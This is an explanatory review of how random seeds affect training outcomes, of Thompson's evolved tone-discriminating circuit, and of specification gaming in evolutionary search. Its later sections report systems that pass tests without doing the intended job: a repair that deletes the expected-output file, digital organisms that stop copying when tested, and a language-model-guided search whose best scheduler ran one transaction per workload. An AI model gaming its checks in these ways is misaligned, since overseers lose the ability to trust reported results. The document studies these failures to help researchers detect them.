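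Mistakes can be consistent across seeds. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stage in training when Pythia models do worse than chance on a task involving repeated names. All nine runs examined had this dip. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%, but one run fell to 14.7% and another only to 36.3%. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), models from three seeds mostly agreed on tests of grammar, and the larger disagreements tended to involve constructions on which accuracy was low.

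Runs with different seeds can produce similar results on one measure and very different results on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. All three models always reasoned in Greek, and the average length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six fine-tuning runs of a speech-recognition model whose word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by 8.57 points on another collection.

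Some architectures are more sensitive to the seed than others. Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, trained two kinds of network to predict air pressure over the surface of a wing section. An ordinary network learns a single weight for each connection, while a Kolmogorov-Arnold network learns an adjustable curve. The researchers tried 280 seeds for the ordinary network (a figure caption gives 334) and 468 for the Kolmogorov-Arnold network. The ordinary network's results varied relatively little, but some seeds gave the Kolmogorov-Arnold network very large errors. The type of connection may not be the whole reason for the difference, because the ordinary network also had about 725,000 adjustable numbers and the Kolmogorov-Arnold network had only 6,875.

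### Initial weights and data order

Most of these comparisons do not show whether the initial weights or the order of the training data caused the differences. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Jaraiz and colleagues separated the two. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences to initialisation, but they appear to have used the runs released by van der Wal and colleagues, in which both vary at once.

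Changing the seed may not change every source of randomness in training. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the initial weights and dropout, but the code did not pass it to the part that shuffles the data, so all three runs in each group had the same data order. The speech-recognition runs all started from the same weights, so their 8.57-point spread came from data order and dropout.

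Two studies varied each source of randomness separately while holding the others fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models of 300 million parameters under each condition. *The FID Lottery* (2026) covers image generators, whose training also adds random noise at every step. The table gives the spread between runs as a percentage of the spread when all the sources varied. Spread is the standard deviation of the loss for the language models and of an image-quality score for the generators.

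| What varied between runs | Language models | Image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% |
| Initial weights only | 93% | 67% |
| Data order only | 88% | 51% |
| Training noise only | not used | 77% |

If the initial weights and the data order acted independently and their effects added up, the squares of their separate percentages would sum to the square of the total, which is 1. The sum is about 1.64 for the language models (0.93² + 0.88²) and about 1.3 for the image generators. The effects therefore overlap, and no fixed share of the variation is due to the initial weights. Either source alone can produce most of the variation in the language models' loss. In the image generators, though, varying only the data order gave nearly identical scores in most runs and much worse scores in a few.

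A likely explanation is the sensitivity to small changes described earlier. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in the starting weights makes two runs disagree on as many predictions as two different seeds do. Jordan reproduced the result, though it depended on how long training lasted. If such a small change is enough, a different data order can have much the same effect as new initial weights, because it also leaves the weights slightly different after the first few steps.

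This may be one reason why earlier studies disagree. According to Jordan's survey of the literature, two studies found that initial weights influenced predictions more than data order did, while another found the reverse. Zhao and colleagues cite another study, of fine-tuned language models, in which the two contributed equally. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studied Pythia runs that varied one source of randomness at a time. It found that the kinds of text that most influenced the model changed at similar stages of training in every run, with data order perhaps causing slightly more variation than initial weights.

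The effects of data order can also fade. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers trained to identify which of several language models had written a text. When the models had the same initial weights and differed only in data order, the classifiers became less accurate as the models' training continued. The paper attributes this to the models having seen the same data by then. LeDoux's arithmetic networks are an exception, because a fixed data order, repeated on every pass, determined whether the network learned the task at all.

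## How mutation and selection built a circuit nobody designed

Evolutionary algorithms can produce working designs even though mutations are random. One of the best-known is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. His record of the run shows how the random numbers affected each stage.

### Mutation operators

The form of a mutation depends on the genotype. For a string of bits, the usual operator flips each bit with a small probability, so 10110 might become 10010. For a list of neural-network weights, a common operator adds to each weight a random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 0.1, about two-thirds of the changes are smaller than 0.1 in magnitude and about one in 20 is larger than 0.2.

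When the genotype is a program, the algorithm can treat it as a tree. The program x × x + 3 has the plus sign at the top, x × x on one branch and 3 on the other. Subtree mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a random new one. If x − 1 replaces the 3, the result for x = 2 drops from 7 to 5. If the mutation selects the top of the tree, it replaces the whole program.

The same mutation operator can have large or small effects, depending on the encoding. In ordinary binary notation, 0111 stands for 7. Flipping the last bit gives 6, while flipping the first gives 15. By choosing the encoding, the designer influences which candidates a single mutation can reach.

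Many evolutionary algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Single-point crossover cuts both strings at the same random position and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. This can bring together useful pieces from both parents, but it can't give any bit in the child a value that neither parent has in the same place.

### How often to mutate

If mutations are too rare, nearly all offspring are exact copies and the search makes little progress. If they are too frequent, they destroy earlier gains faster than selection can preserve them, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Suppose a genotype has 1,000 bits where any change does harm. With a mutation probability of 1 in 1,000 per bit, 37% of copies keep all 1,000 intact. With a probability of 1 in 100, only about one copy in 23,000 does.

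The theory behind Thompson's choice of mutation rate came from Inman Harvey, also at Sussex. Harvey's *FAQ SAGA* gives a rule of thumb that, for strings of bits under a standard strength of selection, each copy should receive about one mutation in the part of the genotype that matters. He calls the rest junk, though it may become useful later. If two-thirds of a 100-bit genotype matters, the rule gives about 1.5 mutations per copy. He adds that being wrong by a factor of two or three makes little difference, but a factor of ten or more is "bad news".

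With mutation alone, a population would change at random. Selection can only copy existing candidates, so without mutation it would fill the population with copies of the best one from the first generation, which in Thompson's experiment was useless.

### Thompson's experiment

Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes the search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both tones were square waves, which switch between a high and a low voltage. The circuit was to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

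He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire by writing bits into its memory. The experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could apply a simple logic function to signals from its four neighbours and pass signals on. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, which set each cell's function and connections.

Thompson gave the circuit no clock, and no external resistor and capacitor to time the input, though either would have made the task easy. Each cell responds in under 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so a signal would take at most half a microsecond to pass through all 100 cells in a row. One cycle of the 10 kHz wave takes 100 microseconds. The cells therefore had to produce behaviour thousands of times slower than their own responses, and Thompson reports that many people thought this was impossible.

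A desktop computer started the run by generating 50 random strings. It loaded each string into the chip, tested the resulting circuit, and ranked the strings by score. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings were offspring of parents chosen at random, with higher-ranked strings more likely to be chosen. The expected number of offspring was twice as high for the top string as for the middle one. Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and each offspring received 2.7 mutations on average.

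An average of 2.7 mutations across 1,800 bits means each bit has a 2.7/1,800 = 0.0015 probability of mutating. The chance that all 1,800 bits stay the same is 0.9985^1800, or about 7%, so about three of the 49 offspring in each generation had no mutations.

### The fitness function

Each circuit heard ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in a random order that changed every time. During each tone, an instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage over time. If iₜ is the reading for tone t, the score was

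fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the five 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the five 10 kHz tones) |

where k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. In words, the score measured how far apart the average output voltages were for the two tones. The vertical bars make the result positive whichever average is larger, so either tone could have the high output.

The constants corrected a flaw in the test. A circuit that only copies its input to its output is useless, and its average output voltage should be the same for both tones. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with both constants set to 1, these circuits scored just enough to trap the search. Thompson measured the difference and chose constants that gave copying circuits a score of zero.

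### From a constant voltage to a working circuit

An oscilloscope connected to the output let Thompson see how the best circuit changed over the generations.

| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple when high | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple when high |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Still roughly a copy of the input |
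| 1,400 | Mostly high, with a strange waveform | Mostly low, with a strange waveform |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | Steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |

None of the 50 random circuits showed any ability at the task. The best circuit in the first generation did not respond to its input, and measurement noise gave it a score slightly above zero. By generation 220, the best circuit was mainly copying its input. Copying the input exactly scores zero, so any real advantage at this stage came from small departures from copying.

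The half-finished circuit of generation 650 scored well because the score depended on the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. Its output averaged nearly 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone. For the 10 kHz tone it copied the input, a square wave that is high half the time and so averages about 2.5 volts. The difference was about half the largest possible, though the circuit still failed as a detector for the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, the output for the 1 kHz tone was an almost perfect 5 volts.

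This tidy behaviour had disappeared by generation 1,400. The best circuit now produced irregular waveforms for both tones, but an output that is mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other can separate the averages further. Later the outputs swapped, so that the 1 kHz tone gave the low voltage. Inverting the outputs does not change a circuit's score, so selection did not act against the swap.

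The last rare spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100, and another 1,000 generations brought no visible improvement. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

### Why 250,000 trials were enough

A run of 5,000 generations with 50 circuits each makes 250,000 trials, or about two weeks of testing at five seconds per trial. A string of 1,800 bits has 2^1800 possible values, or about 10^542, so the run sampled a negligible fraction of them.

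A simpler problem, matching one particular string of 1,800 bits, shows how so few trials can be enough. The score is the number of correct bits. The search starts with a random string, which has about 900 bits wrong, then flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the change only if the score rises. When k bits are wrong, the chance that the next flip corrects one is k/1,800, so the average wait is 1,800/k flips. The waits from 900 wrong bits down to one add up to about 13,300 trials. Independent random guesses would take about 10^542 trials on average, because they keep none of the earlier gains.

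This process is called cumulative selection, and it needs a score that rewards partial success. If the score in the example were 1 for a perfect match and 0 for anything else, every flip before the last would score 0. Selection could not favour helpful flips over harmful ones, so the search would do no better than guessing.

In earlier experiments, Thompson recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold that separates a digital 1 from a digital 0, and those experiments failed. A mutation that shifted the voltage without crossing the threshold could not improve the score. The integrator detected such shifts, and because selection ranked circuits by score, even a tiny lead could earn a circuit more offspring, as long as measurement noise did not hide it.

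Matching a string is an imperfect analogy for Thompson's task, which had no single correct string and in which the effect of one bit depended on many others. Nobody knows what fraction of the 10^542 strings would work. The final circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Even if the bits for the other 68 could take any value, this design would account for only about one string in 10^173. There may be a vast number of other working designs, but they would have to make up about one string in 250,000 for random guessing to have a good chance in the same number of trials.

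### A population of near-copies

The population began as 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, but Thompson found that its members had become genetically similar before fitness began to rise. He measured this with the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ, which is about 900 for two random strings of this length. The finding suggests that crossover did not assemble the circuit from pieces of a solution scattered among the original strings.

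Harvey argues that the strings in any genetic algorithm's population become similar, typically within the first ten generations. Some strings leave several offspring and others leave none, so in a small population the descendants of a few strings soon take over. How similar the population stays depends on the balance between selection, which reduces variation, and mutation, which adds it.

Most of the initial variety was therefore gone before it could contribute to the improvement. Crossover has little to combine when parents are nearly identical, so the new bit values had to come mainly from later mutations. Without selection, a line of descent receiving 2.7 mutations per generation would accumulate 13,500 over 5,000 generations, or 7.5 for every bit in the string. Selection removed many of these changes, but Harvey and Thompson's *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way* (1996), a companion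 analysis of the same run, found that the population still moved far through the space of possible strings while its members remained genetically similar.

The search began with random strings, and a different set might have led to a different circuit. One successful run isn't enough to tell how different. Even a rerun with the same random numbers might have produced another circuit, because noise in the voltage measurements could reverse the ranking of two similar circuits and change the rest of the run.

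Harvey and Thompson suggest that mutations with no effect on fitness may have been crucial. These neutral mutations let a population drift between strings that perform equally well, and each string has its own set of neighbours one mutation away. A population that seems stuck may therefore reach an improvement that was not available a few hundred generations earlier.

Raman and Wagner (2010) found this kind of structure in digital logic circuits. Circuits that compute the same function form large networks connected by small changes, and the circuits close to each network compute a wide range of other functions. This supports the general idea, but the chip in Thompson's experiment did not behave as a digital logic circuit.

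### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson first removed every cell and wire that had no connected path to the output, which left about half of them. To find more cells to disable, he used a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and kept it fixed if the circuit still worked as well. In the top-left corner, disabling one cell did too little harm for the program to detect, but disabling several did noticeable harm. Thompson checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

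Several of the 32 remaining cells had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Another cell had two active connections running through it, but no other cell used the result of its own logic function. Fixing that result still severely damaged the circuit. Thompson concluded that these cells must affect their neighbours by some other route, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

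Such effects are possible because a logic gate is physically a strong amplifier. Its output usually goes all the way to the high or the low voltage, and engineers give signals time to settle there, typically by using a clock. The evolved circuit had feedback loops and no clock, so in-between voltages and tiny delays could affect its behaviour. Thompson writes that some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

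The search could use these effects because every candidate ran on the real chip. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions between all its parts, which is impractical. Engineers instead divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson et al., 1999) proposes that conventional methods therefore never consider most possible circuits. A search that only measures results doesn't need these restrictions, or even a wiring diagram. EEJournal's *designless brain like chips created through artificial evolution* describes the same approach with a network of up to 100 gold nanoparticles. The researchers don't know exactly how the particles are connected.

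The small number of working cells may be another product of mutation. Thompson had earlier found that populations can settle where mutations do less harm. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a test problem with two fitness peaks. Single mutations were very damaging on the higher peak but did little damage on the slightly lower one, and the population almost always moved to the lower peak. In the tone circuit, a design that relies on fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can do harm. The final core also fits Harvey's rule. Its 32 cells have 576 bits, which received an average of 0.86 mutations per copy at a rate of 0.0015 per bit.

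### Temperature and location on the chip

The circuit had previously received only the two test tones, but it also distinguished other high and low frequencies. Its output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output switched rapidly between 0 and 5 volts. At about 31 °C, the chip's temperature during the experiment, both test tones were well inside the ranges that produced a steady output.

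Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Either change shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. When hot, the circuit briefly dropped to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone, and when cold, it briefly rose to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit worked reliably over the range of about 10 °C that the population had experienced during evolution. Layzell points out that this range is small by conventional standards.

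Thompson tested how much the circuit relied on one patch of silicon by loading the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The fitness of the previous best circuit fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness. After 100 more generations in the new region, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but another member worked perfectly. The small differences that remained in the population were therefore still useful, even though most of the initial variety was gone.

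The circuit also performed worse in later tests on other chips of the same type. The fitness function neither required nor penalised dependence on one chip and a narrow range of temperatures, because every test took place under those conditions. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked under all these conditions would score well.

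### What later work explained

Engineers can sometimes work out how such a circuit keeps time. Thompson had also evolved a 4 kHz oscillator in a simulation of 100 gates, each with a delay of about one nanosecond. According to Layzell, analysis showed that the circuit combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency. For example, oscillations at 10,000,000 and 10,004,000 cycles per second drift in and out of step 4,000 times a second, producing a slow rhythm without any slow component.

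Later analysis explained only part of how the tone circuit works. The output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and its response depends on how long the input has just been high, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. The output settles at the right voltage within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. Yet measurements of power consumption and of signals inside the feedback loops showed no activity while the input was high, so no running process could have been timing it.

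A long pulse must leave the chip in a different physical state from a short one. The researchers guessed that the difference was an electric charge that slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere in the silicon, but they could not confirm it. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The researchers understood the later stages, in which feedback loops amplify the small difference into a clean output. The timing of signals between these loops is critical, and the unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of those signals. Changing the signal delays in a simulation had a similar effect to disabling these cells, which suggests that the cells matter because they fine-tune the delays.

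The researchers also found the first ancestor that responded to frequency. Its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the length of the preceding pulse, while its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell's function ignored. Such mutations are neutral in terms of logic, but on this chip they produced the first sign of the required ability.

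According to Discover magazine, Harvey thought people would come to attribute consciousness to machines as hard to analyse as this circuit, but Thompson did not accept this view.

Progress on evolving circuits directly on such chips slowed when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's model and the industry stopped publishing how the configuration bits worked. Engineers later deciphered the format of a modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, which allowed Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter to repeat some of the early work in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021). They evolved an oscillator, one of Thompson's other tasks, using populations of 50 circuits over 100 generations.

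The score was 1 divided by the difference between the target number of pulses per second and the measured number. The best score rose slowly to a quarter of its maximum over 70 generations, then reached the maximum within five more. In those last five generations, the error fell only from four pulses per second to one. The maximum score also didn't guarantee stability, since the frequency could later stray from the target by as much as 100 pulses per second.

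Whitley and colleagues found the same dependence on physical conditions. Heating the chip to 62 °C raised the oscillator's frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned after cooling. When they loaded the circuit into three other chips of the same model, two produced no output and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency.

Their starting population was less varied than Thompson's. Most random circuits scored zero, often because nothing connected to the output, so the researchers tested random circuits until one scored above zero, which usually took a few dozen attempts. They then evolved the oscillator from a population generated from that one circuit, rather than from 50 independent random circuits. They did not test whether a more varied population would have done better. In 2021 they were still trying to recreate the tone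 circuit, which takes much longer to evolve.

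## Solutions that pass the test and miss the intention

Thompson checked his measuring instrument and found the loophole that had rewarded circuits for merely copying their input. In other experiments, a loophole gave a perfect or nearly perfect score, and the researchers discovered it only when they looked at what the winning candidates did.

### Why selection finds loopholes

An evolutionary algorithm represents the designer's intention only as a score. The genotype contains no description of the task, mutation changes the genotype at random, and selection compares scores. A candidate that passes the test without doing the job will, on average, have as many offspring as one that does the job and gets the same score, and more if it scores even slightly higher.

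Loopholes are also often easier to reach. Lehman and colleagues call them "functionally simpler" than the outcome the designer wants. Suppose one offspring in 1,000 has a mutation that opens a loophole, while the intended solution needs two equally rare mutations in the same offspring, neither useful alone. Only one offspring in a million has both. With 50 offspring per generation, the loophole appears after about 20 generations on average, and the intended solution after about 20,000. By then, descendants of the first offspring with the loophole will probably have filled the population. If they already have the maximum score, the intended solution can't beat them.

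Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici experimented with robots that had two wheels and two light sensors. In a well-known design, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, which steers the robot towards the light. When they let evolution set the strength of the connections, many robots reached the light by spinning in loops instead. The settings that produce spinning take up a very large part of the search space, so random initialisation and mutation are more likely to find them. The well-known design takes up a tiny part because it needs a delicate balance between slight left and right turns. Spinning was a legitimate solution and even worked better at high speed, but a loophole that takes up a large part of the search space is also easier to find.

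In another experiment from the collection, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which were which at random in each generation, so a network had to learn this during its own lifetime. However, they always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could score well by reversing its response after each reward or punishment, whatever the object was. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. Presenting the objects in random order closed this loophole.

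Fitness functions also tend to leave out what experts take for granted. One evolved lens system performed twice as well as designs that earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal, but because nobody had thought to limit lens thickness, one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Four kinds of surprise

Loopholes fall into the first two of the four categories that Lehman and colleagues use to group their anecdotes. In misspecified fitness functions, the score rewards something other than what the experimenter intended. In unintended debugging, the search exploits an unknown fault in the software or hardware.

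The third category covers legitimate solutions that exceed the experimenters' expectations, such as Thompson's circuit. In another example, researchers searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it lay on its back and walked on its elbows.

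The fourth category is convergence with biology, where an evolved system resembles something in nature. In Tom Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, some programs became parasites that used their neighbours' copying code and so needed less code of their own.

The same result can be a loophole or a clever solution, depending on what the experimenter wanted. If the elbow-walking robot had needed to carry a camera on its back, its gait would have been a loophole.

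### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved both the bodies of virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, and the small neural networks that controlled the forces at their joints. He scored movement on land by a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snakelike motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some also turned somersaults, which kept them moving for longer.

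Height helped because a taller body's centre moves further when it falls. In a simplified case, a rigid, uniform column of height h topples about its foot, and its centre moves sideways by h/2. Over ten seconds, its average speed is h/20 metres per second, so a 2-metre column scores 0.1 and a 10-metre column scores 0.5. Each small mutation that adds height therefore raises the score a little. Walking is harder to evolve through small mutations, because a leg contributes little until the forces at its joints are timed roughly right.

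Sims fixed the test by letting each creature collapse before measuring its speed. The simulation first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. With this change, the search produced creatures that crawled, hopped or walked. It could therefore have found these movements under the original test, but falling was easier to find.

Changing a score to close one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by the greatest height of the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now improved their score nearly tenfold, again without jumping. Each was a long pole with heavy blocks on top, and as it fell head first, the foot of the pole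 swung into the air. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would probably have closed this loophole too, since a toppling creature always has some part near the ground.

### Program repairs that removed the program's function

GenProg, a system from 2009, evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. Its fitness function counts how many tests a candidate passes. Westley Weimer, one of its creators, described several of its failures in a talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013). MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

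A list is in order if no item is greater than the one after it. An empty list can't break this rule, so it passes whatever the input was. A further test could require the output to contain every item from the input. Weimer reports that adding tests led to a better repair.

In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with the correct output stored in a file. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the file and output nothing, which counted as a match. With the file gone, other candidates also received perfect scores. Storing the file where candidates could not alter it would have prevented this. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually produced properly repaired programs in all of these GenProg cases.

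GenProg mutates a program by deleting, copying and reordering its existing code, according to *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators. This makes some loopholes easy to reach, because a single deletion can remove a whole feature along with its fault. In one early trial, a web server had a security hole in the code that handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data. None of the five tests of normal behaviour used POST, so GenProg removed the feature. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

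Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the repairs reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Because of errors in the experiments, most of the repaired programs gave wrong outputs even on the inputs in the test suite. The overwhelming majority of accepted repairs were incorrect, and each amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. They examined a whole set of reported repairs, not only the surprising ones, so their results are stronger evidence than the anecdotes and suggest that such failures were the usual outcome for these systems.

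Le Goues and colleagues reply that deleting functionality is sometimes acceptable. In one trial, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP, a language used on web servers, by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. When they replayed 12,000 earlier PHP requests, the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An administrator facing an attack might accept this repair, but a developer who needed the feature would not. The researchers also point out that tests are always partial, so a program can pass them without meeting the full, unwritten specification. Adding tests removes some loopholes but can't guarantee that none are left.

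Weimer therefore suggests asking of any test whether it could be passed by an empty program, one that never finishes, or one that always crashes. These checks are easy and would have caught the sorting failure, but not the loss of the POST feature, because the rest of the server still worked.

### Aircraft braking and faults in simulators

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

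He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The successful candidates applied a force too large for the computer's number format, so the value rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, returns to 0 when it goes past 65,535. The simulator sometimes recorded a force that would have wrecked the aircraft as no force at all, and the fitness function rewarded the absence of stress.

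The score was reasonable here, so the fix should be made in the simulator. It could store forces in a format with a larger range, or reject any candidate whose forces exceed what a real cable can bear. A mutation that makes a number much larger is far more likely to arise than a set of changes that brakes many kinds of aircraft smoothly.

Sims's swimming creatures exploited a different numerical error. His simulator first used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. The energy of a weight swinging on an ideal spring should stay constant, but this method multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω measures how fast the weight swings and Δt is the length of the step. With 100 steps per second, the energy grows by about 1% over one second when ω = 1, and to 2.7 times its original value when ω = 10.

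In Karl Sims's simulation of evolving creatures, those that twitched small body parts very quickly could gain energy from the simulator's errors and swim at impossible speeds. After Sims corrected the physics, the search produced realistic ways of moving.

Fixing the simulator does not always help for long. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own model to calculate the energy. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists changed the model to forbid this, the next solution broke another physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

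### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that competed for computing time in a system with no fitness function. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run faster and so make more copies of themselves. Ofria wanted to learn how organisms come to tolerate harmful mutations, so he tried to stop mutations from making the organisms copy themselves faster.

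One researcher's system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise.

Ofria had used the same inputs in every test. Some organisms now stopped copying when they received those inputs, so the system measured no improvement and let them live. Back in the main environment, with different inputs, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal "playing dead", but the behaviour required no knowledge of the test. The system deleted mutants that copied faster during the test, so any mutation that happened to stop a fast organism from copying on the test inputs gave it a great advantage.

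Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. Organisms could no longer distinguish the test from the main environment by its inputs, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now used random numbers to perform the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that always performed a task would fail the test, while one that never did would pass but gain nothing. One that performed it half the time had a 50% chance of passing and could then benefit from the task later.

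In a simple model of this trade-off, p is the probability of performing the task. The chance of passing the test is 1 − p, and the later benefit is proportional to p, so the expected benefit is proportional to p(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is ½. The actual optimum would also depend on how often mutations triggered another test and how much the task increased the copying rate.

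Ofria eventually stopped relying on a single test of each mutant. Instead, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism as soon as it copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because the system measured the organisms in the environment where their speed mattered.

### How far the anecdotes can be generalised

The collection can't show how often searches find loopholes, because it contains 32 striking stories selected from 90 submissions. Lehman and colleagues think misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in the field, but they did not measure this. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would still rely on the researchers' own reports.

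Publishing conventions make the true rate even harder to judge. Papers describe the final, successful experiments and leave out the earlier attempts. An author who finds a loophole usually closes it, runs the experiment again and reports only the second version. Collections of the best stories don't correct for these omissions, because they exaggerate how often loopholes appear.

A few anecdotes include information about frequency. Richard Lenski and colleagues ran many populations of digital organisms that could evolve a function for testing whether two numbers are equal. About half of the populations evolved it, each with a different program of 17 to 43 instructions. However, this is a count of successes at an intended task. To estimate how often a search finds a loophole, researchers need to repeat the same search many times and examine every run.

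### Forty runs of the same search

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran such repeated searches, using a language model instead of random mutation to propose changes to a program. They compared three search strategies on five tasks, all with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. For each combination of strategy and task, they ran 40 seeds of 200 iterations, or 8,000 proposed programs. Researchers usually report just one run, or at most three.

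Oved and colleagues used these results to calculate the best score a researcher could expect from any number of runs up to 40. With one run, this is the average of all 40 scores, and with 40 runs, it is the highest score. The table shows how each strategy ranked.

| Task | EvoX: rank with 1 run, then 40 | OpenEvolve: rank with 1 run, then 40 | AdaEvolve: rank with 1 run, then 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
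| Scheduling work on language-model servers | 2, then joint 2 | 3, then joint 2 | 1, then 1 |
| Planning data transfers between cloud regions | 3, then 1 | 2, then 3 | 1, then 2 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2, then 3 | 3, then 2 | 1, then 1 |
| Packing circles into a square | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 | 2, then 2 |
| Spreading points in a triangle | 2, then 1 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 2 |

The order changed on four of the five tasks. On data transfers, EvoX went from last place to first. Some of the other changes are less striking because the scores were close. On server scheduling, for example, the three strategies all scored about 26 with one run, within 0.05 points of each other.

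Strategies can rank differently by average score than by best score. Suppose one strategy always scores 5, and another has a 90% chance of scoring 3 and a 10% chance of scoring 10 on each run. The first is better on average, by 5 to 3.7. Over 40 runs, however, the second has a 98.5% chance of scoring 10 at least once, and its expected best score is 9.9. The first strategy is therefore the better choice for a researcher who can do only one run, and the second is better for one who can do 40.

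Running each search for longer does not always make up for doing fewer runs. For server scheduling with a tenth of the full budget, four runs of 196 iterations worked best for EvoX, while 36 runs of 22 iterations worked best for OpenEvolve.

### The scheduler that ran one transaction

The highest score for transaction scheduling came from a loophole. Each program had to schedule three workloads of 100 database transactions so that the transactions finished as early as possible. The score was 1,000,000 divided by the sum of 1 and the total finishing time. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, because it scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 99 in each. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced a program like this.

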